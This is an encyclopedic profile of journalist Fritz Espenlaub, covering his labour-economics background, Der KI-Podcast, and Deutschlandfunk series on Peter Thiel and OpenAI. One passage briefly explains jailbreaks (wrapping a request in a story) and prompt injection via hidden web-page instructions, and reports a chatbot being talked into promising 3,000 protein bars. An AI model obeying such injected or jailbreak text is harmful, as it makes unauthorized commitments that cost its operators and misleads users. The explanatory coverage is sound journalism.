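# Fritz Espenlaub: Bayerischer Rundfunk journalist and co-host of Der KI-Podcast

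## Economics, technology writing and training at Bayerischer Rundfunk

Fritz Espenlaub is a German journalist in Munich who reports mainly on artificial intelligence and digital change. Since 2023 he has co-hosted *Der KI-Podcast* ("The AI Podcast"), a weekly ARD programme, with Gregor Schmalzried and Marie Kilg. He has also hosted two Deutschlandfunk series, one on the investor Peter Thiel and one on OpenAI, and published a book in 2026. He came to journalism from economics, after working at two institutions that study labour markets and advise governments on them.

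Espenlaub works for both Bayerischer Rundfunk (BR) and ARD, according to *Fritz Espenlaub*, his profile from the literary agency Marcel Hartges. BR is Bavaria's public broadcaster, as *Field Trip 1*, a student's account of a visit to its Munich premises, explains (Pongrácz, 2025). BR and Germany's other regional public broadcasters belong to the ARD association. They run their own stations and also make programmes under the ARD name, so someone who works for BR can present an ARD podcast.

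### Labour-market research

Espenlaub studied Philosophy and Economics at the University of Bayreuth, according to *Fritz Espenlaub* (2026), a guest profile from Berlin's international literature festival (ILB). An older speaker profile, also titled *Fritz Espenlaub*, from the Munich technology magazine and events community 1E9, lists a master's degree in the same subjects but no university. The two profiles probably refer to the same degree, but neither gives a year.

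He then worked at the OECD in Paris, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that compares their economies and advises their governments, and at the IAB, Germany's Institute for Employment Research. 1E9 describes him as a former "researcher and policy consultant" at the two, but does not specify which role he held at each or which job came first. It lists his background as empirical labour-market economics and data science.

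Empirical labour-market economics uses surveys, payroll data and official records to find out who has work, what it pays and why that changes. Some of this work is measurement, such as the OECD's unemployment rate for its member countries, which was 4.9 percent in May 2026. Causes are harder to establish. If people who take a training course find jobs faster than people who don't, the course may have helped them, or more employable people may have been more likely to sign up. Much of the field's statistical work goes into telling such explanations apart.

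IAB describes its task as connecting research and practice by advising policymakers at every level. The research areas in its 2018 annual report include economic forecasting, migration, regional labour markets and programmes that help people into work.

Two studies by other researchers give an idea of what the work involves. In *Folgen des technologischen Wandels für den Arbeitsmarkt* ("Consequences of technological change for the labour market"), Grienberger, Matthes and Paulus (2024) looked at how far technology could take over the tasks in each occupation in Germany. They then counted the employees in occupations where technology could replace at least 70 percent of the tasks. That group grew from 34 percent of employees covered by social insurance in 2019 to 38 percent in 2022. IT and natural-science occupations were among those with the steepest rise in replaceable tasks. The figures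 measure what technology could do and are not a forecast of job losses. The researchers caution that employers cannot always make full use of the potential.

The other study, listed on the OECD's author page for economist *Jonas Fluchtmann*, is about how workers end up at better firms. It used records that link employees to their employers in 17 countries from 2000 to 2019. Researchers can use such records to follow workers between firms and compare the firms' wages and productivity. Direct moves between jobs accounted for about as much turnover as moves into or out of employment but did far more to bring workers to productive, better-paying firms.

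No OECD or IAB publication naming Espenlaub has come to light, so the questions he worked on there are unknown beyond the general field.

### From 1E9 to Bayerischer Rundfunk

Espenlaub next did a traineeship at BR. Medientage's *Fritz Espenlaub*, a speaker profile from a Munich media conference, places it after the OECD job but gives no dates. A traineeship (*Volontariat*) is structured, paid training on the job, and many German journalists enter the profession through one. BLM's *Checkliste für eine gute Hörfunkausbildung* (2026), a checklist for radio training from Bavaria's regulator of private broadcasting, calls for a mentor who gives feedback, fair pay, and time outside the station with trainees from elsewhere, for example on a course of several weeks. BR is a public broadcaster and sets up its own training, so its programme may differ.

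Espenlaub was already covering technology during his traineeship at BR. His 1E9 profile from that time lists him as a BR trainee, a 1E9 author and the host of the technology podcast *Besser Früh Als Nie* ("Better Early Than Never"). The profile is undated, but 1E9 has had speakers only since 2019, and the profile doesn't list *Der KI-Podcast*, which suggests it was written before that programme began in 2023.

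No article of his from 1E9 or the traineeship has been found, so it is unclear when he first wrote about AI or what he argued. His reasons for leaving research are also undocumented. He studied work as an economist, and it remains part of his subject, which Medientage describes as how AI is changing society, the economy and work.

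## Der KI-Podcast since its launch in 2023

Espenlaub has co-hosted *Der KI-Podcast* since 2023, according to ILB, so he joined in its first year. No account of the first episode has come to light, so it is unclear whether he presented it. The programme probably launched in or before the summer of 2023. A copy of its feed on My Podcast Data lists 103 episodes next to chart positions from July 2025. At one episode a week, the first would date from August 2023, or earlier if the programme took breaks. It seems to have taken one in 2024, when the feed lists no episodes between 18 June and 20 August.

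The programme's description starts from the claim that AI is no longer a topic for the future. The programme promises to look at what AI is doing to work, education and society, how people can use it in daily life, and what happens when anything on the internet could be fake, with hosts who "separate the facts from the hype".

### The other two hosts

Gregor Schmalzried is the programme's host and team lead, according to his 1E9 speaker profile, *Gregor Schmalzried*. He is a freelance journalist who also advises companies on generative AI and teaches the subject at Landshut University of Applied Sciences. His book *Wir, aber besser* ("Us, but Better") came out in November 2025, according to Medientage's *Gregor Schmalzried*.

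Marie Kilg is a journalist and product manager who worked on the German-language personality of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. She later became Chief AI Officer at Deutsche Welle, Germany's international broadcaster, where she set up the central AI team. Tech Show Frankfurt's *Marie Kilg*, a 2026 conference profile, also credits her with launching an AI-powered newspaper columnist in 2022 and calls her Germany's Journalist of the Year 2023. Like Schmalzried, she both reports on AI and works as an AI consultant, while Espenlaub's profiles mention no consulting work.

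Schmalzried told Kronenbürger, in an interview in *AI in newsrooms Between a tool and a turning point*, that the hosts are so prominent because the team wanted listeners to recognise their voices and understand their perspectives. He argued that AI now does better than journalists at explainers where nobody cares who wrote them, such as what to do about sunburn, and thought that people with a recognisable viewpoint would matter more. Much of *Der KI-Podcast* is explanation, so on this view the hosts are a large part of what it offers over a chatbot.

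### Format and audience

BR24 and SWR produce the podcast together and release a new episode every Tuesday. The show notes for ten episodes from 30 April to 27 August 2024 illustrate the format. Episodes ran for 28 to 42 minutes, usually with two of the three hosts. Most addressed one question, such as whether self-driving cars had finally arrived or what happens when AI models learn from AI-written text. Nine of the ten ended with a segment called "What did we do with AI?"

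Espenlaub appeared in five of these episodes and was on the editorial team for all ten. The June 2024 notes describe him as a freelance journalist and presenter at BR and 1E9, focusing on technology and business. Later profiles say he works for BR and ARD but don't specify on what terms.

Neither BR nor ARD appears to have published download figures for the programme. In the last week of July 2025 it ranked between third and sixth among science podcasts on Apple's German chart, and between 56th and 73rd among all podcasts. On Spotify's German science chart it was eighth or ninth. These are good positions for a programme about one technology, though chart ranks don't show how many people listen.

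The speaker profiles make stronger claims. 1E9 calls Der KI-Podcast the number one German-language podcast on AI, and Tech Show Frankfurt calls it Germany's most successful. Both were promoting a speaker, and neither gives a figure to support its claim. Accelerate Tomorrow's *Gregor Schmalzried*, another event profile, more modestly calls it "one of the leading AI podcasts". The awards in the hosts' profiles are for their own work or for other programmes.

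BR also covers AI on *IQ – Wissenschaft und Forschung*, a separate science podcast. The philosopher Benjamin Lange appeared on it in February 2026 to discuss whether chatbots can lie, according to the *#podcast* page where the Munich research centre MCML lists its members' media appearances.

### Language models and a football forecast

The show notes list each episode's questions, chapters and recommended reading. They seldom record the hosts' conclusions, so they are better evidence of the subjects Espenlaub covered than of his opinions.

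On 28 May 2024 he and Schmalzried explained how systems such as ChatGPT work, taking the three letters of GPT in turn. "Generative" means the model produces text, one word or part of a word at a time. It gives every possible continuation a probability, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. "Pre-trained" means it learned those probabilities beforehand from a very large body of writing, by predicting the next word and adjusting itself after errors. "Transformer" is the network's design, which lets the model weigh each word against the others around it. The episode set out to explain how such a simple principle could produce machines that seem to understand the world.

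In the episode of 18 June 2024, during the European Football Championship in Germany, Espenlaub and Schmalzried discussed whether AI could already predict the winner. They first looked at algorithms that supposedly predict the future, then at how language models make forecasts. Finally, they had several AIs compete to predict the result of Germany's next match, against Hungary.

*Der KI-Podcast* linked to the ChatGPT conversation behind the prediction, but its notes don't record the score any of the AIs predicted. Germany won 2–0 the next day. Even a correct prediction would have shown little, because one match is not enough to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one.

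Asking a language model for a score is also a problem because the probability it gives to the word "two" depends on the text it was trained on and the text it is given, and isn't the probability that Germany will score two goals. Its answer can be reasonable if the training text included a lot of sensible football analysis, but it may not account for an injury from the day before unless the model can search for the news.

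The episode's reading list included stronger cases for machine prediction, such as research on forecasting and financial markets with language models, and GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model. Weather is a much better test than a football tournament because a weather model learns from decades of measurements, and its developers can check thousands of forecasts against what happened. The hosts also listed a 2016 article about an algorithm for choosing between Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, and Chris Anderson's 2008 essay *The End of Theory*, which argued that with enough data, scientists could find useful patterns without first having a theory to explain them.

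Espenlaub and Schmalzried had already looked at AI in science on 30 April. They began with the "delve problem", chatbots' overuse of certain words such as "delve", which researchers have used to estimate how much scientific writing involved AI. They then discussed a University of Würzburg project in the rainforest, a University of Jena project applying GPT-3 to chemistry, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They also asked whether the great hopes for AI in research were justified.

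### Chatbots, regulation and AI risk

Two of Espenlaub's 2024 episodes dealt with what companies should let their chatbots do. The first, on 7 May, was about getting around a chatbot's restrictions. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and a "jailbreak" is a prompt that gets past the refusal, for example by presenting the request as part of a story. A "prompt injection" adds instructions that override the developer's, sometimes by hiding them in a web page or document that the model will read. Kilg described getting a chatbot to promise her 3,000 protein bars. The reading list included a court case in which an airline was liable for its chatbot's mistakes, so such promises can cost a company money.

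In his part of the episode, Espenlaub discussed DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, and who decides what AI models say. This was about eight months before DeepSeek made headlines around the world. The episode notes link to a post about the chatbot and the Tiananmen massacre of 1989, a subject that China censors. They also link to a RAND report on whether language models reveal more dangerous information about biological weapons than a Google search does. Most people would want a chatbot to refuse to help with a biological weapon, but a developer can use much the same methods to stop it discussing a massacre. The main discussion ended with the question of whether chatbots should answer every question.

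The second episode, published on 4 June, was recorded live at TINCON, a digital festival for young people in Berlin. Espenlaub presented it with Christian Schiffer, an editor on the podcast who also ran BR24's internet desk. They asked the audience whether society should ban "artificial people". OpenAI had just shown a new voice for its GPT-4o model, described in the episode notes as joking and almost flirtatious. The episode raised the suspicion that AI companies make chatbots lifelike because it brings them attention and money. The audience was also asked whether the law should intervene when companies use people's fascination with humanlike machines to sell products.

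The reading list includes *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (2023), in which the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued for a ban on AI that passes for human. He compared such AI to counterfeit money, which damages everyone's trust in money, including that of people who never handle a forged note. He thought fake people would damage trust between humans in the same way, and he wanted heavy penalties for making them or passing them on.

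Another item is an article about teenagers who make friends with chatbots. These teenagers generally know that they are talking to software, so a law against deception would do little for them, but banning lifelike chatbots altogether would take away something that many of them value. The notes do not record which side Espenlaub took or how the audience responded.

On 14 May 2024, the programme had covered the larger fear that AI could kill everyone, in an episode Schmalzried and Kilg presented without Espenlaub. They started with the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment about an AI that is told to make paperclips and uses up everything else, including people, to do so. They then discussed alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and asked whether the danger was real or "Spinnerei" (crankish nonsense). The reading list leaned towards the history of the fear,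 with items on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, Stephen Hawking's 2014 warning and the effective altruism movement. It included no technical research on alignment.

Crucitti (2026) interviewed Espenlaub in September for the Swiss news site Watson, which introduced him as an AI expert. The interview, *Plötzlich ausgebrochen* ("Suddenly Broken Out"), covered whether an AI that escaped human control could wipe out humanity and whether the United States and China were in an arms race.

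In June 2026, he was also due to lead a session at Waterkant, a festival in Kiel, on Europe's place in that contest. PulseAugur's *Europe's AI Future Debated at Waterkant 26 Festival*, an automated summary of the announcement, describes the session as an interactive discussion of who "we" want to be and where Europe is heading with AI. The organisers' slogan for it was to think afresh instead of copying others.

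## The Thiel and OpenAI series and a book, 2025 and 2026

While *Der KI-Podcast* continued weekly, Espenlaub also hosted two six-part series for Deutschlandfunk, a national public radio station run by Deutschlandradio. *Die Peter Thiel Story* came out in 2025 and *Die OpenAI Story*, about the company that makes ChatGPT, in 2026. He made both with Jasmin Körber, Klaus Uhrig and Christian Schiffer, the editor who had joined him on stage at TINCON in 2024.

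### Die Peter Thiel Story

Peter Thiel is a German-born American billionaire who co-founded the payment company PayPal and was the first outside investor in Facebook. He also co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies, intelligence agencies and police forces. He backed Donald Trump in 2016, and in 2022 he spent about $15 million supporting the Senate campaign of JD Vance, a former employee who became vice president in 2025.

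The fullest account of what the series argues is in the Austrian Parliament's *Verleihung der Concordia-Preise 2026* (2026), which records a prize ceremony in Vienna on 30 April 2026. The journalist and filmmaker Barbara Kaufmann gave the speech in the winners' honour. She said the series describes Thiel as a man of power who never intervenes directly but works through networks. In her summary, he has a grand, almost metaphysical story to tell, centred on an idea of freedom that is incompatible with democracy. She called the world the reporters found behind his public image authoritarian, apocalyptic, Darwinist, cold, elitist and anti-democratic.

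Kaufmann was there to praise the series, so her summary is not neutral, but parts of it fit what Thiel has said and done in public. In a 2009 essay, *The Education of a Libertarian*, he wrote, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." His support for Vance is an example of influence through other people. On the apocalypse, he argued in lectures in San Francisco in 2025 that an Antichrist could take power by promising to protect people from catastrophes such as nuclear war or runaway AI.

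The word "anti-democratic" is more open to dispute. In his essay, Thiel wanted to escape politics altogether, through the internet, space travel or floating settlements at sea. He didn't propose abolishing elections. But he also spent millions on a Senate race, which he would have had little reason to do if he only wanted to escape politics.

Kaufmann also criticised other journalists. She recalled that about ten years earlier, respected international media had portrayed Thiel as a visionary and a man of action, next to whom democracy looked rather old. She thought the four reporters avoided doing the same because they distrusted that image and spent years researching what was behind it.

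### Who made it

ILB and Marcel Hartges describe Espenlaub only as the host of the Thiel series. In the transcript, however, jury chair Heide Schmidt credited the series to a team of four authors, with Uhrig as director, and the prize went to all four by name. Espenlaub was therefore an author as well as the presenter, but no published credit shows how the four divided the research or the writing.

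The idea was Uhrig's. According to Kaufmann, he developed it before anyone was talking about a second Trump term, and it didn't suit newsrooms that were short of money and focused on daily news. Uhrig recalled that every other German editorial department he approached asked who Thiel was and whether he mattered to them. Wolfgang Schiller at Deutschlandfunk saw the point at once and commissioned the series. Thiel was relevant to Germany because police in several states, including Bavaria and Hesse, use Palantir's software.

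ILB says the series has had more than eight million streams and calls it one of Germany's most successful podcasts of recent years. If every listener had played all six parts once, eight million streams would mean about 1.3 million listeners. The number who heard at least some of the series is probably higher, because many people give up after an episode or two. ILB does not explain where the figure comes from, and a festival has reason to present its guests well, but the figure is still firmer evidence of an audience than anything available for *Der KI-Podcast*.

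### The Concordia prize for press freedom

The prize came from Presseclub Concordia, an Austrian journalists' association that has given awards since 1997. The German series was eligible because the Austrian public radio station Ö1 had also broadcast it. Uhrig admitted that the team would probably not have thought of entering otherwise.

Schmidt said that in the press-freedom category the jury had narrowly chosen the Thiel series over an investigation of reporting conditions in the Gaza war by twelve media organisations, including *Die Zeit*, *Der Standard* and ZDF. The jury admired the investigation's meticulous research but preferred the Thiel series because it covered both the partial destruction of press freedom and how it was happening, while the public looked on without loudly calling on politicians to stop it. Schmidt added that journalism should prompt people to react as well as inform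 them.

Those reasons are more about the importance of the subject than the quality of the evidence. The jury clearly thought the series was good journalism, but in its published reasons it didn't discuss particular findings or how well the series supported them.

Thiel's best-known conflict with the press was with Gawker, a New York gossip and news site that published an article about his private life in 2007. Years later he secretly funded the wrestler Hulk Hogan's lawsuit against the site for publishing part of a sex tape. In 2016 a Florida jury awarded Hogan $140 million, and Gawker went bankrupt and closed. Thiel defended this as a way to deter one publication that bullied people, and the jury did accept Hogan's privacy complaint. The objection is that a billionaire who secretly funds other people's lawsuits can keep them going until a publisher runs out of money, and that other newsrooms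 may then avoid even accurate reporting on rich people.

Uhrig, who collected the prize for the team, argued that this fight was not over. He told the audience that Thiel and Aron D'Souza, who had worked together against Gawker, were now behind objection.ai, a website that had opened two weeks earlier. He said people who feel that a journalist has misrepresented them can use it to go after that journalist with AI. He also worried about very rich people buying media, which he called "journalism as prey", and named Jeff Bezos's *Washington Post* and Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. He thought this made public broadcasting more important, because it is harder to buy. Uhrig has an interest in that conclusion because he works with public broadcasters, but it is true that nobody can simply buy Deutschlandfunk.

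These were Uhrig's opinions. Espenlaub was not at the ceremony, and there is no known interview in which he gives his own view of Thiel.

Axel Springer, the German publisher of *Bild* and *Die Welt*, took a very different view of Thiel and chose him for its 2026 award, according to TheWrap's *Peter Thiel, Who Secretly Bankrolled Gawker Lawsuit, to Receive Axel Springer Award*. The company defended the choice as a way of engaging with controversial ideas and people. Kaufmann's complaint was about admiring portraits in the past, but the award suggests that the disagreement over how to treat Thiel continues.

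### Die OpenAI Story

Deutschlandfunk announced the second series on 5 May 2026 and released all six parts in its app on 19 May. It renamed and reused the Thiel series' feed, so existing subscribers received the new episodes automatically. The feed listing in Deutschlandfunk's *Die OpenAI Story* (2026) also includes a trailer for *Tech Bro Topia*, a series by Hartwig Vens about the worldview of Silicon Valley's billionaires, in which Espenlaub had no part.

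According to the trailer text for Deutschlandfunk's *Die OpenAI Story* (2026), Sam Altman and Elon Musk wanted to develop AI for the good of humanity. Then ChatGPT arrived, and the trailer describes what followed as a story of great visions, gigantic egos, betrayed ideals and loss of control.

Altman, Musk and others started OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that aimed to benefit humanity without having to earn a return for investors. Thiel was among those who pledged money, which is one link between the two series.

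The betrayal is harder to establish, and it began before ChatGPT. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. In 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money and pay them a limited return, and Microsoft put in $1 billion. Musk later sued, alleging that OpenAI had abandoned its mission. OpenAI has answered that advanced AI costs far more than donors would ever give, and it has published emails in which Musk accepted the need for a for-profit company. Whether OpenAI betrayed its ideals depends partly on whether the non-profit could have kept competing without investors, and on whether it needed to compete at all.

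The series centres on Altman. Deutschlandfunk's *Die OpenAI Story* credits him with turning a small research laboratory into a technology empire worth billions, and describes the series as the story of "an unleashed technology" and the man who shaped it. Ö1's *Die OpenAI-Story (1)* (2026) gives the first part's title as "Der große Verkäufer" ("The Great Salesman"), presumably a reference to Altman, and lists the Austrian broadcast for 10 August.

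Part three covers the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. According to the summary of Deutschlandfunk's *Der ChatGPT-Moment* (2026), millions of users stormed the servers and Google declared a "Code Red", although the release was only meant to be a test run. OpenAI did call it a "research preview". The summary compresses the timing a little, since OpenAI counted its first million users after five days. If OpenAI did not expect a hit, the commercial race that followed was partly an accident, and "betrayal" is a less obvious word for it.

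The next part covers the weekend in November 2023 when the board fired Altman, which Deutschlandfunk's *Der Blip* (2026) describes as a surprise to everyone. The directors said he had not been consistently candid with them. They could fire him because the non-profit's board still controlled the company and owed its duty to the mission, not to investors. Nearly all the staff then threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Insiders began calling the episode "the blip".

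This is probably the strongest evidence for those who think OpenAI strayed from its purpose, because the founders' safeguard failed the first time the board used it against the chief executive. Altman's defenders can reply that the board explained itself badly and that the employees, who knew the company well, sided with him.

Part five of the series returns to a subject that Espenlaub and Schiffer had already discussed before an audience in Berlin. The chatbot becomes more and more human and starts to speak, and Altman's favourite film comes true, according to the summary in Deutschlandfunk's *Her* (2026). In the film *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with an AI system voiced by Scarlett Johansson. When OpenAI presented GPT-4o's new voice in May 2024, Altman posted the single word "her". Johansson then revealed that she had turned down his request to voice the chatbot, and objected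 that one of its voices sounded very much like hers. OpenAI replied that the voice belonged to another actress, but withdrew it.

The last part moves on to a competitor, Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. According to Deutschlandfunk's *Rote Linien* (2026) ("Red Lines"), Anthropic had built a model called Claude Mythos that found thousands of security flaws in software, and only the big technology companies got access. A list of such flaws is equally useful to people who want to repair them and people who want to break in. Restricting access gives the makers of widely used software time to fix it first, but it also lets a few private companies decide who may use a very powerful tool, while everyone else has to wait for the repairs.

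"Loss of control" could refer to OpenAI's board losing control of its chief executive in 2023, or to the worry about what Mythos can do and who holds it. Deutschlandfunk's summaries don't specify which is meant. They also name no interviewees or documents, so they outline the argument without the evidence for it.

There is no known press review of either series, and no known response from Thiel or OpenAI. The speeches in Vienna are the most detailed assessment of the Thiel series. *Die OpenAI Story* came out too late to be included in them.

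### The book and the Berlin festival

Espenlaub's book is *Das Ende der Welt ist erst der Anfang* ("The End of the World Is Only the Beginning"). The agency Marcel Hartges lists it with the publisher Droemer and the year 2026, but gives no exact date or description. No review or interview about it has turned up, so its argument is unknown. The agency describes his wider interests as politics, society and technology, especially where technical innovation meets cultural upheaval, and says he speaks on geopolitical change as well as AI.

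He was also a guest at the International Literature Festival Berlin in 2026. The festival's profile of him mentions his podcasts but not the book, so it is unclear whether he was there to present it.
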